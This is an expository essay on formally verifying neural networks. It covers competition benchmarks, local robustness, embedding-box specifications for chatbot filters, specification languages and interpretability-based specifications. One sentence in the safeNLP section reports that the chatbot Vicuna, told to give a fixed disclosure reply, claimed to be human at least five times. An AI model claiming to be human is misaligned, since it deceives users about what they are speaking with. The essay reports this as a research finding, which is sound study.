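| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Five tools settled every instance for the lattice networks, which can have 67 million parameters but have only two inputs and a special structure. VGG-16 is even larger, but its benchmark has only 18 properties. Some of these allow just one pixel to change, which is much easier to verify than a change to the whole image.

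The vision transformers are the smallest image networks in the table and among the hardest to verify. A transformer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and it uses functions more complicated than ReLU, so bound propagation tends to be less accurate. The benchmark's designers had already simplified the networks, which have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The properties concern changes of at most 1/255 to each colour value. The designers left out images that an attack could fool or that an older method could easily verify, so the result of 123 out of 200 understates how the tools would do on typical images.

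A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. That result may be unreliable, because ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers warn that their selection may hide such errors, since it left few counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

Binary networks have very simple weights, nearly all of them 1 or −1, yet no tool proved any of the 45 properties of the traffic-sign classifiers. Counterexamples show that 36 of these properties are false, which explains most of the failures, but nobody knows whether the other nine are true.

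The training method also matters, because some methods reward a network for being easy to certify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used such a method to train six image classifiers, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties for up to 1,000 seconds each. The verifier settled all but 2,994 of them.

α,β-CROWN failed more often on classifiers trained to withstand smaller changes to the image. Among those trained for changes of 2/255 to each colour value, it left 6.6% of properties unsettled for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider one. Among those trained for 8/255, it left about 1.3% unsettled at either width. But the standard network trained for 8/255 classified only 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 84% for its 2/255 counterpart, so a developer may have to accept lower accuracy to get a network that is easier to verify. The competition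 took 60 instances from this collection, deliberately including many of the slowest, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

Another benchmark tests how much the worst case matters in practice. It turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, using much the same translation as the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools settled all 100 formulas, which have up to 100 variables, so tools can handle at least some networks of this size that were built to be hard.

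The other benchmark, Relusplitter, isolates the effect of representation. It takes a network and a property and builds a second network that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It rewrites ReLUs that were always on or always off for the inputs in question so that they switch between the two, which gives a verifier more cases to consider. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, though the rewritten networks came with three times the usual time limit. PyRAT, which had settled every ACAS Xu instance, settled 94, and a tool called NNV settled 57. An awkward arrangement of weights can therefore prevent a verifier from proving a true property, but a better verifier can sometimes prove it with the same weights.

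## What is proved about perception and language instead

Most networks that handle images or text have no exact requirement to verify them against, so benchmark designers substitute a property they can write down, usually local robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues recount that interest in robustness grew after Szegedy and colleagues found that image changes too small for people to notice can alter the answer of even a very accurate network. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) write in *The CAISAR Platform* that one practical reason for local robustness's popularity is that it is well defined even when nobody can specify the network's task.

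### Local robustness

For an image x with the label c, the property is:

for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = c.

Here x is one image from a test set, and x′ is any image within distance ε of it. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 1/255, each colour value can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a single proof therefore covers up to 3^3,072 images, a number with 1,466 digits.

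The label c comes from the dataset, where somebody looked at the picture and chose "dog". Nothing in the formula defines a dog. If that person made a mistake, a successful proof shows that the network repeats the mistake on every nearby image. Some versions of the property drop the label and require only f(x′) = f(x), which a network can satisfy by giving the same wrong answer for x and every nearby image.

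The formula also assumes that the label stays correct for every x′. This is uncontroversial for changes of one step, but if ε is large enough, x′ can be a picture of something else, so choosing ε also involves human judgement.

Suppose a verifier proves the property for all of 100 test images. The next image will almost certainly lie outside all 100 regions, so the proofs won't cover it. Even two photographs of the same dog taken a second apart differ by more than one step in many places. The proofs still provide statistical evidence. If the 100 images are a random sample of the network's future inputs, one can be about 95% confident that the property holds for at least 97% of those inputs. Ordinary test accuracy is evidence of the same kind, and both become unreliable if the network is used on images unlike those in the test set.

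A developer could also run a verifier on each new image as it arrives. Murray's certifier would be fast enough for some small networks. But a new image has no label, so the proof could show only that the network's answer is stable.

### A classifier and an object detector

One of the 2026 competition's benchmarks uses two networks that sort small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection into 100 classes. The benchmark's designers drew 100 random test images for each network, according to Ladner and colleagues. For each image, the score for the labelled class has to stay above the other 99 scores under every permitted change to the pixels.

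As with the vision transformers, the designers left out easily verified images, so the share of properties proved does not show what share could be proved for ordinary photographs. About 18% of the instances have known counterexamples. The designers kept these instances to catch tools that report false proofs.

This property does not cover any change that alters some pixels a lot. If the camera turns by a few degrees or snow starts to fall, many colour values change by far more than ε. The property also treats all errors alike, so mistaking a maple for an oak counts the same as mistaking it for a bus.

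An object detector has to find things in an image as well as name them. The competition's YOLO benchmark is based on a well-known detector, but its designers replaced the core with a much smaller network and used images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The network divides each image into 169 cells and proposes five bounding boxes per cell, 845 in total. The property is:

for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then at least one box reports the right object with a confidence above a set threshold.

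This property rules out a serious failure, in which a slight disturbance makes the detector miss an object. But it requires only one good box, so the detector may also report objects that aren't there. For example, a network that reported a person in every cell of every image would satisfy the property for any photograph of a person.

### Images made from a few numbers

The proof about the braking car lacked an exact description of g, the process that turns a scene into a camera image. Several benchmarks replace g with a generative model, a network trained on examples to produce realistic images. Girard-Satabin and colleagues did something similar, but with a hand-programmed simulator.

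In the cGAN benchmark, a generator G takes five numbers. One is the distance to a vehicle ahead, and the other four, z, vary the surroundings. A second network, h, estimates the distance from the generated image. The verifier has to prove that

for every d and z, if d is within r of d₀ and z lies in a given small range, then h(G(d, z)) is within R of d₀,

where R is slightly larger than r. The verifier treats G and h as one long network with five inputs, so the property can refer to a distance without describing what a vehicle looks like in pixels.

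As with the simulator, the proof covers only images that G can generate. G and h were also trained together, with h learning to distinguish real images from generated ones as well. If both had learned to treat 25 metres as 20, they would still be consistent with each other and the proof would still hold. Detecting such an error requires comparing the pair with measurements from a real road.

Another benchmark joins a generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. The verifier must show that the steering command stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. Engineers could then study the aircraft's motion using the formula and margin instead of the network, although the result would still depend on the generator.

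The MetaRoom benchmark computes images from detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms instead of using a learned generator. The property to be verified is that a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. For each pixel, the benchmark gives the verifier the lowest and highest values it takes during the movement. The verifier must account for every combination of values within these ranges, including many that no camera position would produce.

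Some conditions on images can't easily be expressed as inputs to a generator. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that suggests where a car should go next. They found it practically impossible to express "road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on pixels, so they trained another network to recognise such roads.

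### Sentences in a box

Any list of pixel values is an image, even if it shows only noise, but no sentence lies a hundredth of the way from "Are you a robot?" to "Am I speaking with a person?" The safeNLP benchmark therefore uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from sentences. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.

The benchmark is about filters for chatbots. European law requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks, so a developer might want a separate classifier that detects the question in any wording. A second classifier detects medical questions, which a chatbot may need to decline. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, first tried instructing the chatbot Vicuna to give a fixed reply to such questions. Vicuna did poorly and claimed to be human at least five times.

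The properties for the trained classifiers come about as follows.

1. The designers take a question from a dataset, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Programs create variants of it. Some contain typing errors ("Are you a robt?"), others have repeated or reordered words, and Vicuna rephrases the whole sentence.
3. A language model called Sentence-BERT supplies the embeddings, so that each variant becomes a point in a 30-dimensional space.
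4. For each of the 30 coordinates, the designers record the lowest value aᵢ and the highest value bᵢ among the variants. These limits define a box that contains all the points.
5. The verifier has to prove that the classifier f gives every point in the box the same answer.

Written out, the property is:

for every v, if aᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ bᵢ for each i from 1 to 30, then f(v) = "positive".

For one classifier, "positive" means the user is asking about the chatbot's identity, and for the other it means the user is asking a medical question. Both classifiers are tiny, with 128 ReLUs each. The benchmark has 1,080 of these properties.

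The box contains far more than the variants. With two coordinates and three variants, at (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9), the box runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in one direction and from 0.6 to 0.9 in the other. It therefore includes the corner (0.6, 0.6), which isn't near any of the three. That point may match no sentence, or it may match one about something else. A 30-dimensional box has more than a billion corners, and Casadio and colleagues typically drew theirs around 17 sentences.

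The embedding maps sentences to points but not points back to sentences, so nobody can list the sentences in a box. The result is a mismatch between regions of the space and the meanings they are supposed to represent, which Casadio and colleagues call the "embedding gap". The proof also does not cover Sentence-BERT or the chatbot's reply, so even if the verifier proves all 1,080 properties, the chatbot could recognise the question and give a false answer.

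### How much language the boxes capture

Casadio and colleagues measured how many new sentences the regions capture by generating more variants of the questions and counting how many landed in at least one region. They compared two kinds of region, boxes drawn around variants and tiny cubes that extend 0.005 in every direction from a single sentence.

| Questions | Regions | Highest share of regions proved | New variants inside a region |
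|---|---|---|---|
| About the chatbot's identity | Tiny cubes | 98.22% | 1.95% |
| About the chatbot's identity | Boxes around variants | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Medical | Tiny cubes | 99.60% | 0.09% |
| Medical | Boxes around variants | 88.41% | 28.74% |

The cubes get an excellent verification score but are nearly useless. Only 10 of 11,209 new variants of the medical questions fell inside one. The boxes do much better, even though those for the identity questions fill less than 10⁻²² of the volume that encloses the whole dataset.

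The last column looks better than it should, partly because it counts every region, including those that no verifier could prove anything about. The new variants were also altered copies of the same original questions, so a question that a user phrases from scratch would probably land in a box less often. Part of the gain comes from size alone. Cubes ten times wider than the tiny ones capture 38.47% of the identity variants and 28.49% of the medical ones, though verifiers prove fewer of these cubes than of the boxes.

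A box can also contain sentences it shouldn't. Vicuna rephrased a message that asked whether the user was chatting to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new question is no longer about what the chatbot is, but if it goes into the box, the verifier has to prove that the classifier treats it as though it were. Other rephrasings change the content less obviously, as when "How long will I be contagious?" became "How many years will I be contagious?"

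Two people checked a sample of variants for Casadio and colleagues. Of 50 Vicuna rephrasings from the identity dataset, one annotator judged that 10 no longer fitted their label, and the other counted 12. For medical questions the figures were two and none, although the second annotator was unsure about 13. Simple changes to letters and words caused fewer errors. The annotators often disagreed about which variants were wrong, which suggests that even people lack a clear standard for some of these sentences.

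An automatic check can remove some bad rephrasings by requiring their embeddings to point in a similar direction to the original's. With Sentence-BERT, this check discarded a third of Vicuna's rephrasings of the identity questions. But it relies on the same embeddings whose accuracy is in doubt. In a pilot on 48 sentences, *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) found similarity scores of about 0.68 to 0.71 whether or not a statement was part of a sentence's content.

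Casadio and colleagues therefore want developers to report the share of boxes proved along with an "embedding error", the percentage of boxes that contain at least one known sentence from the wrong class. They warn that a specification is more likely to be wrong here than in many other areas of verification.

How much such an error matters depends on the filter. If a box for identity questions contains an unrelated sentence, the chatbot may unnecessarily remind the user that it is a machine. If a developer instead verified boxes of supposedly safe requests, the filter would provably let through any dangerous request inside one.

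### Real faults

Substitute properties can still reveal real faults. A counterexample to local robustness is an image that anyone can run through the network to confirm the error. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to recognise pedestrians because of a slight change in the camera image. They also argue that a network can't learn robustness from data alone, since the property covers inputs that aren't in the dataset. Somebody therefore has to specify the property, even if only to train the network better.

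Counterexamples are less informative for safeNLP, because the verifier returns 30 numbers that may not correspond to anything a user could type. The boxes were still useful in training. Casadio and colleagues trained the identity classifier to give the right answer at the worst points they could find in each box, then tested it on reworded and misspelled questions. The share of identity questions it recognised rose from 71.86% to 94.66%. Users benefit from this whether or not a verifier later succeeds.

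The classifier also raised more false alarms. On the same test, the share of its "positive" answers that were correct fell from 94.77% to 81.25%. This was predictable because the specification only ever requires "positive" answers, so a classifier that answered "positive" to everything would satisfy all 1,080 properties. With a larger embedding model, the trained classifier came closer to doing this. On ordinary test questions, it caught 99.80% of those about identity, but only 60.18% of its "positive" answers were correct.

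A failed proof often gives developers something to fix, but a successful one is harder to interpret. Developers have to check the false-alarm rate separately, with ordinary tests.

### Properties that cover every input

Since local robustness covers only small regions around known inputs, an obvious improvement is to require robustness everywhere:

for every x and x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

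Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that if a network's answer must stay the same whenever no colour value changes by more than ε, the network has to give every input the same answer. With ε = 1/255, for example, one can turn a photograph of a dog into a photograph of a bus in at most 255 such changes, so both must get the same answer.

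Boetius and Leue describe two ways to repair the definition. One limits how much the scores can change between nearby inputs. The other gives the network an extra answer, "not robust here", for inputs close to a border between classes. Both are reasonable requirements, but a useless network can meet the first by giving every input the same scores and the second by always answering "not robust here".

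These properties compare two runs of a network, and most verifiers aren't designed to handle that. Boetius and Leue therefore join two copies of the network. One small helper network generates the pairs of inputs and another checks the pairs of outputs, so an ordinary verifier can treat the whole construction as a single network.

The same method works for a simple form of fairness, in which people who differ only in a sensitive attribute must get the same decision. Boetius and Leue concede that a developer can meet this requirement just by withholding the attribute from the network. That doesn't make the network's decisions fair, because other inputs, such as an address, may reveal much the same information.

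### Better languages for specifications

Until recently, the competition's standard language, VNN-LIB 1.0, made even simple properties awkward to write. It could refer to only one network at a time, and it had no variables for whole images. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example of a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The language also lacked an official grammar, so different verifiers accepted slightly different versions of it.

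*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the successor to the VNN-LIB specification language a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning. A specification can now involve several networks, or values from inside a network, and it must state which number format each network uses. Roy and colleagues checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs. All benchmarks in the competition's main track had a version in the new language.

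CAISAR and Vehicle automatically translate specifications written at a higher level into a form that verifiers accept. CAISAR can load a dataset and apply a property to each example in it, and works with nine verification tools. One specification by Alberti and colleagues requires two networks to give outputs within 0.125 of each other for every valid input. Such a specification would help check that a compressed network still behaves like the original. It requires no definition of the task, but if the original is wrong, the copy may be wrong too.

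*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, addresses a different difficulty, which is that engineers think in metres and seconds while networks receive rescaled numbers. Its example is a car steered by a network along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The network uses the current and previous readings from a position sensor. The system-level specification is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

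1. Daggitt and colleagues prove in Agda that the car stays on the road if the network f meets one condition. Whenever the current reading x and the previous reading y are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, |f(x, y) + 2x − y| must be less than 1.25.
2. The network receives its readings rescaled, so that −4 metres becomes 0 and 4 metres becomes 1. Vehicle converts the condition automatically, and the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625.
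3. A verifier called Marabou checks the converted condition on the trained network.
4. Vehicle passes the result back to Agda, which completes the proof about the car.

An engineer can judge whether 3.25 metres is a sensible limit for this road, but few people would notice a wrong digit once that limit is rescaled to 0.90625 for the network. Languages like Vehicle prevent such translation errors and let people who know the problem but not the network read the specification.

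They don't determine which property to write. Daggitt and colleagues say that finding the right condition usually takes deep expertise in the problem. That expertise was enough in their example because the network's inputs are positions on a road, and the laws of motion connect them to safety. If the network received camera images instead, an engineer could declare in Vehicle that Pedestrian is a function from images to true or false, but would still have to write its definition.

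## Whether a readable representation helps without a specification

Suppose engineers replace a pedestrian detector f with a program p that people can read, and p gives the same output as f for every image. No current method can do this for a real detector, so this assumption is as favorable as possible to the claim that opaque weights stand in the way of verification.

### Identical outputs

In the standard form, a specification for the two versions reads:

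for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

for every x, if P(x) then Q(p(x))

Since f(x) and p(x) are always equal, the two statements are either both true or both false. The same holds for properties that compare several runs, such as local robustness, because they also depend on the component only through its outputs. Any counterexample for the network is also a counterexample for the program.

The replacement can still greatly reduce the work a proof takes, as an "absolute value" instruction did for the stack of ReLUs. But somebody had already stated the bound to prove for both versions of the stack. For the detector, the requirement is that p(x) = "pedestrian" if and only if Pedestrian(x), and Pedestrian(x) is still undefined.

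An engineer can't get the definition from the code, because the code shows only what p does, not what it should do. Suppose p reports a pedestrian whenever it finds a head-shaped region above two leg-shaped regions. If the engineer copied out that rule as the specification, p would satisfy it. But p would also miss a wheelchair user with a blanket over her legs, and under that specification, the miss would count as correct.

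The argument covers only requirements about inputs and outputs. Two programs with identical outputs can differ in how long they run, which files they open and how they reach an answer, and changing the representation can matter a great deal for requirements about these things.

### Four combinations

Real systems exist for each combination of readable or opaque with specified or unspecified.

| | A formal specification exists | No agreed formal specification |
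|---|---|---|
| Readable code | CompCert, a verified C compiler: researchers proved that the translated program behaves as the original does | PDF viewers: years of formalisation produced no accepted specification |
| Opaque weights | ACAS Xu: verifiers settled all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples | Open-world pedestrian detector: researchers prove substitute properties such as local robustness |

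These four cases were selected, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it. CompCert's developers designed it to be proved correct, and the ACAS Xu properties specify only part of the desired behavior, for networks with only five inputs. Opacity also matters more in the specified column than the table suggests. Local robustness was specified exactly for the small vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN, the competition's overall winner, left 77 of 200 instances unsettled.

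PDF viewers are the most informative of the four, because programmers wrote them in ordinary code and opacity can't explain what happened.

### PDF viewers

Galois spent several years formalising PDF as part of SafeDocs, a project of the American military research agency DARPA, even though the format looks easy to specify. PDF has a published standard, huge numbers of example files, and many independent programs that read it. Galois worked closely with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard, and built a new language, DaeDaLus, for describing document formats.

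In a large collection of PDF files, some followed the standard closely and others were malformed in ways designed to exploit a weakness in a viewer. Both groups were easy to classify, but they were a minority. Nobody could say whether the remaining files were good or bad.

Dodds attributes this to the incentives of viewer developers. When a file doesn't open, users tend to blame the viewer rather than the program that wrote the file. Developers therefore make their viewers repair faulty files, and each viewer does it slightly differently. If a bug in accounting software produces an invoice with two versions of its last page, one viewer might show the first version and another the second, with a different total.

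The source code shows what each viewer does with the invoice, but not which total the customer should see. Using one viewer's behaviour as the specification would be exact, but it would make every other viewer wrong wherever they differ, even where the chosen viewer's developers had guessed.

At the end of the project, Galois had a formal specification that matched neither existing viewers nor the team's own view of correct behaviour. Dodds says it is unclear how to get from there to something more rigorous that people would accept.

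Dodds concludes that PDF has no precise and coherent specification to be found, but the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that PDF lacks one people agree on. The PDF Association could, in principle, order every viewer to reject every file that breaks the standard. That rule would be exact, but users would hate it because files they open every day would stop working. Specifying a pedestrian detector is harder, because even a committee with complete authority could not write its ruling as a condition on pixels.

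The problem extends beyond PDF. An article in Communications of the ACM calls specification the Achilles' heel of formal verification and says that even basic software building blocks lack agreed specifications.

### Simpler weights, same property

Researchers have also tried changing the representation of perception networks. In *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Postovan and Eraşcu (2023) looked for accurate networks whose weights are nearly all 1 or −1. Each such weight needs one bit instead of 32, and multiplying by it either leaves a number unchanged or flips its sign, which suits a car's limited computing power. They also wanted classifiers that people could formally verify.

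The competition uses three of these networks. Two keep a small number of ordinary weights, and the third has 1,005,584 parameters, all binary. On German traffic signs, the first two classified about 96% and 95% of test images correctly, and the fully binary one classified 82% correctly.

None of this changed the property to be proved, which was local robustness. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) turned the networks into a benchmark. For each of the three networks, it uses three images and five limits on how far each colour value may change, from 1 to 15 steps, which gives 45 instances. No tool has proved any of them, as the results for hard benchmarks showed. Proofs of all 45 would have covered only inputs close to nine photographs.

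Ladner and colleagues report that the first network's accuracy fell from 96% on German signs to 88% on Belgian signs and 82% on Chinese signs. The designers had already removed every class of sign without a German counterpart, leaving 23 of the 62 Belgian classes and 15 of the 58 Chinese ones. A requirement that the network recognise a stop sign in any of the three countries would need a definition of a stop sign, which can't be found in the network's weights of 1 and −1.

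A more radical change is to build the whole network from logic gates, as in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025). Every value in such a network is true or false, so a verifier can translate each gate directly into a few clauses of a 3-SAT-style formula. For a gate that computes c = a and b, the clauses are:

- a or not c
- b or not c
- c or not a or not b

All three clauses hold exactly when c has the right value. Joining the clauses for every gate gives a formula that describes the entire network exactly, without rounding or overestimated ranges. Few representations are easier for a prover to work with. The properties in the paper are global robustness and fairness, which researchers had already been trying to prove about ordinary networks.

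### What readable code does offer

Readable code lets people object to things that nobody thought to forbid. If p contained the line "ignore any figure shorter than 1.2 metres", a reviewer would think of children and reject it at once. A verifier would not have flagged the line, because no specification covered height. The reviewer only has to recognise a mistake on seeing it, which is much easier than defining correct behaviour in advance. But this works only if the code is short enough to read, and a faithful translation of a large network might run to millions of lines.

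Readable code can also make partial specifications easy to prove. Dodds's example is the borrow checker of the programming language Rust. It examines a program's text and rejects the program unless it can guarantee the absence of memory errors. A PDF viewer written in the safe part of Rust has that guarantee even though there is no agreed definition of a PDF.

Three other partial specifications are useful for AI components, though in each case the advantage over a network is smaller than one might expect.

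A detector should not open files or send data over the internet. A tool can check code for this by searching every instruction for forbidden calls. The weights of a network don't need this check, because running them involves only arithmetic, but the software around the network still does.

A detector's confidence should lie between 0 and 1. If the last line of the program returns min(max(v, 0), 1), the bound holds for any v, so the proof doesn't depend on the rest of the code. Engineers can put the same line after a neural network and get the same proof.

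A loan program should not use an applicant's sex. If the code never reads that variable, two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision. The equivalent check on a network is whether all the first-layer weights on that input are zero. A network trained with the input will rarely pass, so a verifier would have to examine the decisions themselves. Readable code has an advantage here, but the simplest solution in both cases is to withhold the input. As with Boetius and Leue's version of fairness, withholding it doesn't by itself make the decisions fair.

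The most valuable benefit is that code divides into parts, some of which have specifications of their own. A readable detector might work like this:

1. Correct the distortion caused by the lens.
2. Select regions of the image that might contain a person.
3. Decide for each region whether it shows a person, and draw a box around it if so.
4. Where several boxes overlap heavily, keep the one with the highest confidence.
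5. Calculate how far away each remaining box is.

Optics and geometry specify the first and last steps. The fourth also has an exact requirement: every discarded box must overlap heavily with a box that remains. Proving that the program meets this requirement would rule out a bug in which it deletes the only box around a pedestrian. The third step is the original problem applied to a smaller image. Dividing the detector therefore confines the missing specification to one step, where developers can concentrate their tests, but doesn't supply it. The third step doesn't have to be readable, either. It could be a neural network while the other steps are ordinary code.

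Some learned systems have a similar division built in. In *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), a model first predicts concepts from an image, such as "black wings", and then uses learned rules that people can read to predict the answer. One can ask a standard prover whether the rules guarantee the following:

whenever the model predicts "black wings", it predicts neither "white wings" nor "pigeon".

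This is possible because the model's predictions are combinations of its rules in ordinary logic. A network selects which rule to apply to each image, so the formula includes a true-or-false variable for each rule and requires that only one be true. The proof then holds whichever rule the network selects. However, it takes the predicted concepts as given. If the model wrongly detects black wings on a white bird, its answer can be wrong even when its rules are correct.

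### Concepts from inside the network

A supporter of the opacity claim can reasonably reply that networks recognise most pedestrians, so something inside them must represent whether a person is present. If researchers could find that representation, they might use it to define Pedestrian(x), which nobody has managed to define by hand, and so supply the missing specification.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, tried this with the on/off settings of ReLUs. They started from the problem that the regions in local robustness proofs are too small to contain new test images. A pattern of settings can cover a much larger region. In the earlier network g(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), with x from 0 to 1, the first ReLU is on and the second is off at x = 0.8, and the same is true for every x above 1/2. The pattern recorded from that one example therefore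 covers half of the input range, while a local robustness region around it with ε = 0.01 would cover only 0.79 to 0.81.

For a network that reads handwritten digits, the method works roughly as follows.

1. Run many images of a 7 through the network and record which ReLUs are on.
2. If nearly all the images turn a ReLU on, the pattern for 7 requires it to be on. If nearly all leave it off, the pattern requires it to be off.
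3. The pattern leaves all other ReLUs free.
4. A verifier tries to prove that every image that fits the pattern for 7 gets the answer 7.

Geng and colleagues proved properties of this kind over large regions with patterns that still covered 84% of the digit images. They also proved that no image can fit the patterns of two different digits. On CIFAR-10, patterns let them verify regions ten times wider than before.

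A pattern that fixes fewer ReLUs admits more images, so a proof about it covers more of them. Because the original method fixed many ReLUs unnecessarily, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* looks for the least restrictive pattern that is still enough for a proof. *Prophecy* (2025) continues the wider effort to infer formal properties from the activity of a network's units.

### Agreement with itself

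These proofs have a circular element. Let c(x) be an internal concept that is supposed to mean "there is a pedestrian", whether it is a pattern of ReLUs or something more sophisticated. The property is:

for every x, if c(x) then f(x) = "pedestrian".

Suppose the network never learned to recognise wheelchair users. For an image of one, c(x) is false and the detector reports no pedestrian, so the property holds. It also holds if c(x) is wrongly true for a mannequin and the detector reports a pedestrian. In the extreme case, c(x) could be defined as "f(x) = 'pedestrian'". Every network satisfies that specification, including one with random weights.

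A proof of this kind shows that a network's output is consistent with its own internal state. This is useful because a failure would reveal a detector that registers a person and then reports an empty road. But correctness requires a standard by which the network could be wrong even when its output matches its internal state. Geng and colleagues' patterns have some connection to such a standard, because people labelled the images of 7s. For an unlabelled image, however, the only evidence that it shows a 7 is that it fits the pattern.

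The best answer is to take the concept from another source and have people check it. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, to test ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes. CLIP converts an image or a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers, and the vectors for an image and its caption should point in similar directions.

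1. For a concept such as "metallic", they averaged CLIP's lists for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The average gives the concept a direction.
2. ResNet18 also summarises each image as 512 numbers before its last layer. The team trained a matrix and a list of constants to translate these into CLIP's numbers.
3. The strength of a concept in an image is how closely the translated list points in the concept's direction.
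4. A solver checks properties such as "if the classifier answers 'truck', the concept 'wheels' is stronger than the concept 'ears'".

The check is mathematically simple. Let z be the translated list, and let q₁ and q₂ be the directions for "wheels" and "ears", each scaled to length 1. The strengths are (z · q₁)/|z| and (z · q₂)/|z|. Both are divided by |z|, so the solver can compare them using the linear inequality z · q₁ > z · q₂. The classifier's last layer is linear too, and the solver needed at most a few seconds per property.

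To check whether the concepts matched their names, Mangal and colleagues used photographs in which people had marked 18 attributes, such as wheels, wings and tails. From these they derived 522 expectations, including 72 for trucks, that a relevant concept should be stronger than an irrelevant one. They then measured how often real test images met each one. For trucks the rates were consistently high, except where the concept was "text".

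The proofs were less successful. The properties held only in small regions of the space of 512 numbers, much as in local robustness, and a few of the regions where every property held contained only a single point. The team also tried requiring the properties for all possible inputs, but they learned nothing useful from failures on noise, and the set of realistic images has no exact definition to put in P.

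One photograph shows how hard it is to keep the standard separate from the network. ResNet18 classified a plane as a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when it received the photograph directly, but when it received ResNet18's internal numbers through the translation, it also answered "ship", so the concept meant to expose the error reproduced it. The team could have avoided this by letting CLIP process every image itself, but the verifier would then have had to reason about all of CLIP as well as all of ResNet18. They state that their proofs are "sound only with respect to the interpretation" that CLIP gives to each concept.

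*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) keeps the two separate by using a specification network, a second network h whose only job is to recognise the condition in the requirement. For a car, the property could be:

for every x, if h(x) = "stop sign" then f(x) = "brake".

Because h doesn't depend on f, the two can disagree, and engineers can examine each image on which they do. But if both were trained on similar photographs, they may miss the same unusual signs.

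People can measure the error rate of such a standard by checking it themselves, but a proof that a detector matches it then adds less than it seems to. Suppose people compare h with their own judgement on 3,000 random images and find no mistakes. They can be about 95% confident that h is wrong on fewer than one image in 1,000. If a verifier proved that a detector f always agrees with h, the same limit would apply to f. But people could have reached that limit without a proof by testing f on the same 3,000 images.

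The proof becomes useful when developers rely on h repeatedly. After they retrain f, they can run the verifier again without having people label more images, and they can use one well-tested concept in the specifications of many components. The proof also guarantees that f does not fail on rare images where h is right. The specification is only as good as the evidence for h, which applies only to images like the ones people checked.

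### How faithful the readings are

Using internal concepts also requires an accurate account of how a network works internally. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks compute their answers, usually check their accounts on a limited number of examples. Two studies from 2026 instead use verifiers to check such accounts on whole regions of inputs.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, study circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to account for its behaviour on a task. To test a circuit, researchers fix the output of every other component, often at zero, and see whether the answers stay the same. Hadad and his co-authors require this everywhere near the chosen images:

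for every z within ε of a chosen image, the outputs of the circuit and the full network differ by at most δ.

The verifier treats the circuit and the network as one large network with a shared input. An algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, removing each one if the property still holds without it. The usual version of the algorithm tests the property only on sample inputs.

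| Task | Circuits found by sampling that have the property | Average components, by sampling | Average components, with proof | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

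All circuits found with the verifier have the property by construction, and they are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Sampling takes less than a second, however, while the verifier needs far more computing time even for these small networks. Most of the sampled circuits stopped matching the network somewhere very close to the images used to find them, which is a reason to be cautious about explanations that researchers have tested only on examples.

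Small circuits are easier to understand, but an algorithm that looks for one by removing components one at a time can miss a smaller one. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a circuit with three components that output x₂, x₁ and x₁, where each input is 0 or 1. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The two copies of x₁ always cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy alone can change the output, which makes both look essential, yet removing both together changes nothing. They prove that this problem doesn't arise if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions that guarantee this property.

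These proofs use the full network as the standard for judging a circuit. If the traffic-sign network mistakes a dirty stop sign for a speed limit sign, a faithful circuit will reproduce the mistake to within δ. An engineer might find the cause more easily in a circuit of 30 components than in the whole network, but must already know that the answer is wrong.

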